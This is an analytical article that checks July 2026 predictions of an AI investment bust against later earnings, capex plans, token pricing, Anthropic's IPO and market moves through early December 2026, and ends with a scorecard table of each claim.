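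Zitron overstated the developers' share. He wrote that they probably provided at least 75% of Google's AI revenue. But he also quoted UBS's forecasts for 2026 of $35.6 billion from computing for the two developers and $28.3 billion from Vertex, the service through which other companies use AI models on Google's cloud. On those figures, the developers' share is 56%. By his own totals for fiscal 2027, the developers account for $197 billion of the three cloud companies' $304 billion in AI revenue, or 65%, and other customers account for the remaining $107 billion.

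Zitron would count much of that $107 billion as dependent on the developers too, because the cloud companies earn some of it by selling access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. That is fair when considering what would happen if Anthropic failed. But a bank that uses Claude through Google is paying with its own money, and its spending is the kind of demand that Zitron said barely existed.

The same is true of some of the computing the developers buy. If a bank pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic spends $60 of it on Google's machines, Google's $60 ultimately comes from the bank. If Anthropic spends $150 on the machines, investors have to supply at least $50. So a large computing bill is worrying mainly to the extent that the developers' customers do not cover it.

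The cloud companies disclose little that could settle the matter. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said on its July earnings call that 90% of its cloud revenue came from outside the two leading AI developers. Zitron correctly objected that Microsoft's definition of cloud revenue includes office software and part of LinkedIn, but the figure is more useful than he allowed. Wells Fargo's 23% of Azure's $100 billion comes to $23 billion. If that is a tenth of Microsoft's cloud revenue, the total is about $230 billion, which is possible for a company with over $300 billion in annual revenue. Hood and Wells Fargo could both be right. The two developers may be vital to Azure's growth but much less important to Microsoft as a whole.

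Zitron also wrote that the cloud companies had invested $77 billion in the two developers, "far outpacing" the revenue they got back. His own figures contradict this. He put the developers' 2026 spending at about $52.5 billion with Amazon and Google, plus up to $33.6 billion by OpenAI with Microsoft, for a total of up to $86 billion. Still, $77 billion would pay for most of a year's computing, so the worry about circular deals applies more to these two customers than to the rest of the market.

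Zitron was least convincing when he treated Anthropic and OpenAI as equally unable to pay their bills. Anthropic's prospectus showed positive cash flow in the first half of 2026. His description fits OpenAI better. He reported that OpenAI expected to spend $750 billion on computing over three and a half years, or about $214 billion a year, which is more than eight times its annualized revenue in February.

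In September, Zitron (2026) added in *Dead Money* that $200–300 billion of Nvidia's chips were sitting in warehouses or in data centers that had no power for them. He took this as proof that chip sales did not reflect real demand. But he also wrote that OpenAI or Anthropic bought new capacity as soon as it opened. If so, the chips were idle because of a shortage of electricity rather than customers.

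### Why two large customers make a backlog fragile

OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for at least $1 trillion of the combined backlog of about $2.3 trillion at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, according to figures that Zitron cited. At Amazon, the two made up at least $238 billion of $496 billion. Losing either customer could therefore do more harm than if the backlog were spread evenly among a thousand customers.

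If UBS is right that Anthropic will provide 44% of Google Cloud's revenue in 2027, and Anthropic fails to pay, that revenue would be $97 billion instead of $174 billion. It would fall by 8% instead of growing by 64%, while depreciation on the machines continued.

OpenAI and Anthropic are also likely to get into trouble at the same time, because they sell similar products and would suffer from the same price war or the same loss of investor confidence. Each rents machines from several cloud companies. If either failed, those companies would all need new customers for the same kind of machine at once.

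Google's losses would depend on why Anthropic failed. If Anthropic's customers had moved to a better model, that model's developer would need computing power, and during a shortage Google could quickly rent out the machines again. If customers had stopped paying for AI, or needed far less computing power to get the same results, Google might not find anyone to rent the machines.

Zitron wrote that Google expected to turn about 22% of the backlog into revenue within 24 months, but the proportion in Alphabet's filing is just over half. The earlier schedule leaves less time for something to go wrong, but also means that Anthropic has to find the money sooner.

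### Cheap models and falling prices

Dowd wrote that Moonshot's Kimi K3 rivaled OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models "at a fraction of the cost", but gave no price or test result.

A lower price per token does not always make a model cheaper to use. Suppose an American model costs $1 per attempt at a programming task and succeeds 90% of the time, while a Chinese one costs 20 cents and succeeds half the time. Counting only the cost of the models, a finished task costs $1.11 with the American model and 40 cents with the Chinese one. But if an engineer also spends $2 worth of time checking each attempt, the costs are $3.33 and $4.40, so the American model is cheaper.

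The gap in quality therefore matters as much as the gap in price, especially for difficult work. By December 2026, the best open-weight models were Chinese and still some months behind the leading American ones, though a model that far behind is often good enough for easy work. Blake reported that AT&T had cut the cost of some advanced tasks by up to 56% by sending them to cheaper models, and that it wanted open models to handle 60–70% of its AI work, up from 40%. 张 reported that Microsoft was testing open models to partly replace Anthropic's in one of its products.

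Prices were falling fast even without Kimi K3. In September, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent, a 750-fold drop and a much faster decline than the average.

Revenue is price multiplied by use. If customers buy a million tasks at $1 each, the seller takes in $1 million. A year later, at one-thirteenth of the price, each task costs about 7.7 cents:

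| Tasks bought a year later | Revenue |
|---|---|
| 1 million | $77,000 |
| 5 million | $385,000 |
| 13 million | $1,000,000 |
| 20 million | $1,540,000 |

Use has to grow more than 13-fold in a year, or about 24% every month, for revenue to rise at all.

Few sellers need use to grow quite that much, because Epoch AI's estimate is for a fixed level of performance and customers often prefer a better model to a cheaper one. Suppose the buyers in the example send 80% of their tasks to a model that now costs 7.7 cents and the hardest 20% to a new model that costs $1. The average price is then about 26 cents, and use has to grow only about fourfold to keep revenue level. Uber and AT&T were dividing their work in roughly this way.

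The evidence on use is patchy, but most of it shows very fast growth. Constantin wrote that companies' AI bills had tripled even as token prices collapsed, because agents call a model many times to finish one task. An earlier headline in The Next Web put the fall in prices at 98%. If both figures cover the same period, use rose 150-fold. Alphabet's token use grew more slowly, by 38% in the second quarter, a rate that would multiply it about 3.6 times in a year. Google Cloud's revenue grew 24% in the same quarter, so the average price its customers paid per token was probably not falling nearly as fast as 13-fold a year, although tokens account for only part of that revenue.

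By September, customers' spending on AI may have stopped growing. Zitron quoted Jurien Timmer of Fidelity, who said that token spending and rents for Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips were all "flat to down". Because prices were falling so quickly, flat spending still meant that use was growing almost as fast as prices fell. Otherwise, rents for chips that old would surely have collapsed. But companies had ordered hundreds of billions of dollars of new chips in the hope that spending would grow.

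Flat spending on tokens is also odd in a quarter when Google Cloud's revenue doubled. This could be because AI developers were buying computing faster than their own sales were growing, to train new models or prepare for future customers. If so, cloud revenue would be a poor guide to what final customers were paying, which is the strongest reason to take Zitron seriously.

The reason prices are falling also matters to data center owners. If a new model can do 13 times as many tasks on the same chips, a 13-fold rise in use only keeps the existing chips busy, and use must grow more than that to justify another data center. LPL Financial considered a hypothetical in which a future model was 100 times more efficient and AI data centers ran at 50% of capacity in 2035.

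After the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its efficient R1 model in January 2025, most hyperscalers kept or raised their spending plans. They argued that people would find so many new uses for cheaper AI that total demand for computing would rise. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Computing was still scarce in the summer of 2026, so the hyperscalers had been right so far. That did not guarantee that demand would keep rising, because use would have to grow faster than efficiency every year.

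Landymore had the opposite worry, that tokens might never be so cheap again because developers were selling them at a loss to win customers. If that is true, prices could jump when the subsidies end. But even if developers were charging only half of what a task cost them, a 13-fold yearly decline would bring the cost down to that price in about three months. Subsidies would be a lasting problem only if they, rather than better models and chips, explained most of the fall in prices.

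### The two stock market listings

Dowd had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to put off their listings until 2027 or later, but Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June and the most in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic sold its shares at $83. They opened at $111.50, briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, and closed just above $97, a gain of 17%, on a day when American stock indexes hit seven-month lows, as Stan reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

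The price is only partial evidence that Anthropic was worth so much, because investors had bought only about 6% of the company. But they had read a prospectus describing its finances, they knew about Kimi K3, and the market was falling. If cheap rivals had been destroying Anthropic's business, it would have been very hard to sell $81.3 billion of shares then.

Dowd appears to have been right about OpenAI's timing. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, told employees on 19 August that the company would be public in 2027, if not sooner, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026). Brockman said in early November that he expected the company to be ready to list in 2027.

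This was hardly a forecast, though. On 29 June, more than three weeks before Dowd's article circulated, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI was considering a delay because its chief executive, Sam Altman, was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. That reason was unrelated to cheap models. Competition may have contributed later, since OpenAI's losses widened over the summer, but the rival that overtook it was Anthropic, which charges premium prices, rather than Moonshot.

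Anthropic's listing also made the cloud companies' backlogs safer for a while. Barclays expected Anthropic to spend about $25 billion with Amazon in 2027, and UBS's estimate implies about $76 billion with Google. The $81.3 billion would cover nearly ten months of that spending even if Anthropic had no revenue. The two banks' estimates may count some of the same spending twice, in which case the money would last longer. But Anthropic's contract with Google runs for five years, so customers will have to pay for most of it.

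## How the warnings compare with what followed

Microsoft and Meta reported earnings on 29 July and Amazon on 30 July, within a week of Roberts's article. The table compares their results for that quarter and the next with the tests he set.

| Company | What Roberts wanted to see | Reported in July | Reported in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Azure growing 39–40% | 43% | 48% |
| Amazon | AWS growth holding near 28% | 37% | 39.3% |
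| Meta | A visible lift to advertising revenue from AI | Total revenue up 28% | Advertising revenue up 26% |

### The reports of late July

Microsoft (2026) told investors that Azure's growth would rise to about 45% in the next quarter. Microsoft's free cash flow rose from $15.8 billion to $19.6 billion in a quarter, even though capex jumped from $31.9 billion to $41 billion. Amy Hood, the finance chief, said that Azure had beaten its forecast because Microsoft got more work out of its existing chips and opened some new capacity early, which customers quickly took up. Azure's growth therefore depended at least as much on how fast Microsoft could supply computing as on how much customers wanted.

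Hood also said that customers had used GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding tool, more than expected after the company began charging for usage in June. This is evidence against Dowd's account of customers retreating from AI billed by usage.

Amazon (2026) reported that AWS had its fastest growth in 18 quarters. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the company's 2026 capex plan from $200 billion to $220 billion, and free cash flow over the previous twelve months turned negative, at −$7.6 billion (Fortune, 2026). The shares still rose 9.4% in after-hours trading (Axios, *Amazon revenue soars as AI investments pay off*, 2026). A week earlier, Alphabet had raised its plan by less and its shares had fallen 7%. So investors did not punish every increase in capex, as Christine Short had suggested the day before Amazon's report.

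Jassy blamed the increase on memory chip prices. If the whole $20 billion went on higher prices, Amazon would get no extra computing for it. This is the clearest example of Dowd's argument that rising costs were inflating capex, although Dowd blamed easy credit and Jassy cited the price of one component.

Meta was again the hardest to judge. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta's revenue grew 28%, but its operating profit fell 8% and its free cash flow shrank to $784 million, compared with an average of about $12 billion over the previous eight quarters. Operating profit at its apps, which include Facebook and Instagram, fell from $25.0 billion to $23.4 billion. Meta (2026) recorded $2.4 billion of legal charges in the quarter, but adding all of them back to the apps' profit would still leave growth of only about 3%. Advertisers were clearly spending more, as Roberts had hoped, but very little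 of the money was reaching shareholders.

### Why Microsoft's plan for 2026 shrank

Roberts put Microsoft's planned capex for 2026 at about $190 billion. By the end of October, the company expected about $170 billion. Most of the difference comes from a change in what counts as capex. Both figures are for the calendar year, so none of the difference comes from Microsoft's financial year ending in June.

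In July, Microsoft began to assume that its data centers and offices would last 25 years instead of 15. American accounting rules generally treat a lease that covers most of a building's life as a finance lease, which Microsoft includes in capex, and a shorter lease as an operating lease, which it leaves out. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year life, so the new assumption can remove a lease from capex even though the rent is unchanged. The change lowered Microsoft's capex forecast to $175 billion, but Fortune (2026) confirmed that actual spending would stay the same.

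The other $5 billion looks like delayed spending. Microsoft had forecast capex of more than $50 billion for July to September but recorded $45.2 billion. Hood attributed the low figure partly to other companies delivering capacity late (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). She expected capex to exceed $50 billion in the following quarter. Dowd had said that physical limits would slow the build-out, and a shortage did hold down Microsoft's capex. But the effect was small, and late deliveries can have many causes besides electricity.

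As of October, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend a total of $720–740 billion that year. Including the $15 billion of leases that Microsoft no longer counted, the total was $735–755 billion, more than the $724 billion analysts had expected in July. None of the four had cut its plans.

### The October reports

Alphabet's results were the most useful to the bears. Its free cash flow was negative for a second straight quarter, which left the total for the previous twelve months at $19.7 billion, down 73% (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*).

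Unpaid customer bills, inventory, taxes and other short-term items also contributed. They used up $17.4 billion of cash, whereas a year earlier such items had added $3.8 billion. Without them, operations would have brought in $59.7 billion, or $8.3 billion more than capex. Some of this cash should return. But inventory had risen again, to $13.3 billion, and a company that sells more hardware each quarter may keep tying up more cash in inventory.

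Alphabet's shareholdings also lost $8.7 billion in value, which lowered its profit, whereas gains on them had raised it in July. Depreciation rose 49% from a year earlier to $8.4 billion, while capex rose 114%. Depreciation was about a sixth of the quarter's capex, so most of the cost that worried Roberts had not yet reduced profits.

Amazon (2026) reported that its free cash flow over the previous twelve months had fallen to −$42.4 billion, about $35 billion lower than the twelve-month figure three months earlier. But AWS's quarterly revenue was about $13.0 billion higher than a year before, and its operating profit rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion, so about 49 cents of each extra dollar of revenue became operating profit.

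This allows the growth to be compared with its cost, which Roberts's test left out. The extra profit would be about $26 billion over a full year. Amazon's capex over the previous twelve months was about $211 billion, so the return was roughly 12% before tax. The same crude method gave 18% for Google Cloud in the second quarter. Amazon's figure is even rougher because some of its capex went to warehouses, robots and satellites.

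Jassy kept Amazon's 2026 capex plan at $220 billion, but the company was spending faster than that. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) reported third-quarter capex of $75.9 billion. Amazon spent $128 billion in 2025, and the fourth quarter of that year probably accounts for $35–50 billion of the $211 billion it spent in the four quarters through the third quarter of 2026. That leaves about $45–60 billion of the plan for the fourth quarter of 2026. Either Amazon expected spending to fall sharply after an unusually high third quarter, or it was going to exceed its plan.

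Amazon's shares fell 7% in after-hours trading, even though AWS's growth easily passed Roberts's test and was faster than in July, when the shares had jumped. D'Innocenzio (2026) reported in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that investors were worried about the loss of cash and that Amazon had also given a cautious forecast for holiday sales.

Roberts had warned that Meta's free cash flow could turn negative, and it fell to −$2.12 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). Meta (2026) reported that operating profit fell 37% and the operating margin dropped from 40% to 20%. The headline figure overstates the cost of AI because the company also paid billions in legal settlements.

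Meta's advertising business was still growing fast. It showed 10% more ads than a year before and charged 14% more for each, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). These figures don't show whether AI had improved the ads or advertisers simply had bigger budgets. Ma reported that Meta increased the lower end of its 2026 capex range to $135 billion and later announced plans to sell $95 billion in shares. The sale would equal about two-thirds of a year's capex.

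Reports differ on how Meta's shares reacted to its results. Euronews' *Meta shares jump 5% as AI investments fuel revenue growth* (2026) appeared before the New York market opened on 22 October. Herrera wrote a week later that the results had sent the shares down. Both could be right if an early gain disappeared once regular trading began.

Microsoft was the only one of the four whose free cash flow remained positive, and its shares rose about 2.5% in after-hours trading. Investors seemed less bothered by spending when the company could pay for it. But four companies provide only weak evidence of this, especially as Alphabet's and Amazon's older businesses had also disappointed investors.

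### The first figures for 2027

Alphabet and Amazon both said their capex would increase significantly in 2027. Gerut wrote that Alphabet's was expected to reach $300 billion but did not say who expected it. Alphabet had promised more details with its next results, so the figure should not be taken as guidance.

Alphabet spent about $91 billion in 2025 and planned to spend about $200 billion in 2026, an increase of $109 billion, or 119%. If its spending then rose to $300 billion, the increase would be $100 billion, or 50%. Growth would slow in both dollar and percentage terms, which is the turn that Dowd described, but Alphabet would still be spending more than three times as much as in 2025.

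The slowdown had not started by the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet's capex that quarter was 114% higher than a year earlier, compared with growth of 100% in the second quarter and 83% in the third quarter of 2025. To reach its target for the year, Alphabet would have to spend at least 126% more in the fourth quarter than a year earlier.

Spending rose so much during 2026 that the next year's total could set a record even if quarterly spending stopped growing before 2027 began. The four companies spent about $207 billion in the third quarter. If they kept spending at that rate, they would spend about $830 billion in 2027, roughly 14% more than they planned for 2026. Testing whether Dowd was right therefore requires quarterly figures.

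### What a seller on 23 July missed and avoided

The Nasdaq Composite closed at 25,138 on the day of July's sell-off, The Motley Fool reported. It then recovered and set a record in October. On 5 November it fell 5.5% to 24,315, which The Next Web put at about 12% below the record. That implies a peak of around 27,600. The index fell again on 4 December, to 24,187, according to Xinhua.

Someone who sold at the close on 23 July first missed a gain of about 10%, but by 4 December had avoided a loss of just under 4% and earned some interest on the cash. Selling a day earlier would have avoided a loss of almost 6%, but ZeroHedge had not yet published either article.

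A 4% saving is a small reward for predicting the end of a historic boom. It would also have been hard to achieve, because the seller had to stay out of the market while it rose to a record. Anyone who bought back near the peak missed the recovery and then lost about 12% by December.

Alphabet's shareholders did better by selling in July than by holding through 29 October. The shares fell 12.64% that day to close at $283.82, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). It was their worst day on record and left them almost 11% below their 23 July close of $317.69.

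Chip shares fell furthest. The PHLX chip index lost a quarter of its value over October and November, the financial news site 24/7 Wall St. reported. A 25% fall cancels an earlier gain of 33%, so someone who sold chip shares on 23 July came out ahead unless the shares had risen by more than a third by the end of September. Such a rise is unlikely, because the Nasdaq as a whole gained about 10% in that time.

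Nvidia's shares fell 20.8% in the month to 6 November, leaving them up only 1.8% for the year, according to *Wall Street's Loudest Voices Split on Whether the AI Trade Is Finished* (Thoelcke, 2026).

Anyone who sold chip shares because of Dowd's earlier warning, in October 2025, probably still lost out. The PHLX index had risen so much by the summer that, if it had stayed at its 24 July level until the end of September, it would have finished November about 25% above where it started the year.

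### Whether shares fell for the reasons Dowd gave

Reuters attributed the losses of 5 November to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction.

Dowd had said that credit would end the boom, and by October weaker borrowers such as CoreWeave were facing much higher borrowing costs. He had also written that customers doubted the value of AI. Cloud growth was at a record, but investors now seemed to doubt whether the builders would earn enough. Luke Lango, an independent analyst whom Gerut quoted, said Alphabet's problem was "how do we pay for it", not a lack of demand.

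Dowd had mentioned local resistance to data centers but not the elections. Eric Weiner, an editor at Bloomberg, argued that the companies behind data centers had backed the Republicans, so states newly under Democratic control had little reason to welcome them. Weiner said investors had been paying for huge growth and were now paying for much less. Most of the elections' effect would come later, because governors elected in November could not have blocked data centers before then.

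Dowd's article did not mention other causes of the fall. Google's search revenue had grown three percentage points less than analysts expected. David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors, whom Gerut also quoted, thought that Google Cloud had done its job and that "the problem is everything else". Interest rates had also risen. Reuters did not list cheap Chinese models, which Dowd had emphasized, among the main reasons for the fall.

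Dowd had also expected credit and spending to falter before share prices did. In the autumn, shares fell while spending was still accelerating and the largest companies were still raising money. Ma reported that SpaceX closed $40 billion of debt financing in the same week as Microsoft's bond sale. Investors may have been anticipating a slowdown that had not yet begun.

### Slower growth or an end to spending

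Bob Elliott, who runs the investment firm Unlimited, titled a November article "Past Peak AI Capex Growth". Saying that growth had peaked is much milder than saying that spending had peaked, and the forecasts supported the milder claim. In the projections Ma reported, the five hyperscalers' capex would rise by almost $390 billion in 2026 and by a little over $200 billion in 2027.

Skanda Amarnath, who heads the research group Employ America, gave a more serious warning on Bloomberg's *Odd Lots* podcast. He said that when this kind of spending cools, it tends to be "more binary. It's on or off." He estimated that business investment sensitive to AI was close to 8% of the economy, and thought that housing or other industries would struggle to replace it quickly. His estimate includes software and industrial equipment, so not all of that investment would disappear if data center construction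 stopped. Amarnath still described the period as a boom.

Timna Tanners, who covers metals and mining at Wells Fargo, called the current spending "pretty sticky" and thought the real test would come in 2028. She and Amarnath may both be right about different parts of a data center. The metals Tanners covers go into the buildings, which are hard to abandon halfway through. Companies order chips only months ahead, so they can stop buying them more easily. Microsoft spent about two-thirds of its second-quarter capex on short-lived equipment, mostly processors. A sudden stop could therefore hurt Nvidia while the construction industry was still busy.

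Jim Cramer, the television commentator, made the bullish case that Nvidia was a bargain at less than 12 times the next year's expected profit. If that profit fell by half, the same share price would be nearly 24 times profit. The low multiple is reassuring only if capital spending on AI holds up, and given the price, many investors apparently doubted it would.

The losses were uneven across the market. Liz Ann Sonders of the brokerage Charles Schwab said about 75% of companies in the S&P 500 had done better than the index over the previous month, up from 17% a few weeks earlier. Dowd was right that a few large companies could drag down the index. But investors had so far moved some of their money into other shares, which differs from the general collapse he had predicted in earlier years.

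### The claims of July and the results so far

| Claim | What happened by early December 2026 | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|
| Dowd: the spending party was about to end | None of the four largest spenders cut its 2026 plan, and Alphabet and Amazon expected to spend more in 2027 | Wrong |
| Dowd: growth in spending was turning down | Alphabet's growth sped up to 114%, but forecasts showed slower growth for the hyperscalers in 2027 | Too early, though likely in 2027 |
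| Dowd: credit was drying up | CoreWeave and similar borrowers paid far more, while hyperscalers still sold bonds | Right about weak borrowers only |
| Dowd: customers were cutting back | Some companies set limits, but growth reached 48% at Azure and 39.3% at AWS | Wrong about total demand so far |
| Dowd: physical limits would slow the build-out | Late deliveries reduced Microsoft's capex in one quarter | Partly right, with a small effect |
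| Dowd: AI shares would fall quickly | The Nasdaq rose about 10%, then fell about 12%, and chip shares lost a quarter of their value | Right about a fall, but he gave no date or size |
| Dowd: OpenAI and Anthropic would probably not list before 2027 | Anthropic listed in November, and OpenAI was preparing for 2027 | Wrong about Anthropic, probably right about OpenAI |
| Roberts: cloud growth would show whether the spending was working | Azure and AWS beat his targets twice | Passed, but his test ignored the cost of growth |
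| Roberts: Meta's free cash flow could turn negative | It fell to −$2.12 billion in the third quarter | Right |
| Roberts: depreciation would catch up with profits | Alphabet's depreciation rose 49%, less than half as fast as its capex | Too early to judge |
| Roberts: investors should buy in stages when prices fell | Alphabet's shares fell almost 11% below their 23 July close, and the Nasdaq was about 4% lower by December | No gain yet on purchases made at July's prices, though waiting to buy the rest helped |
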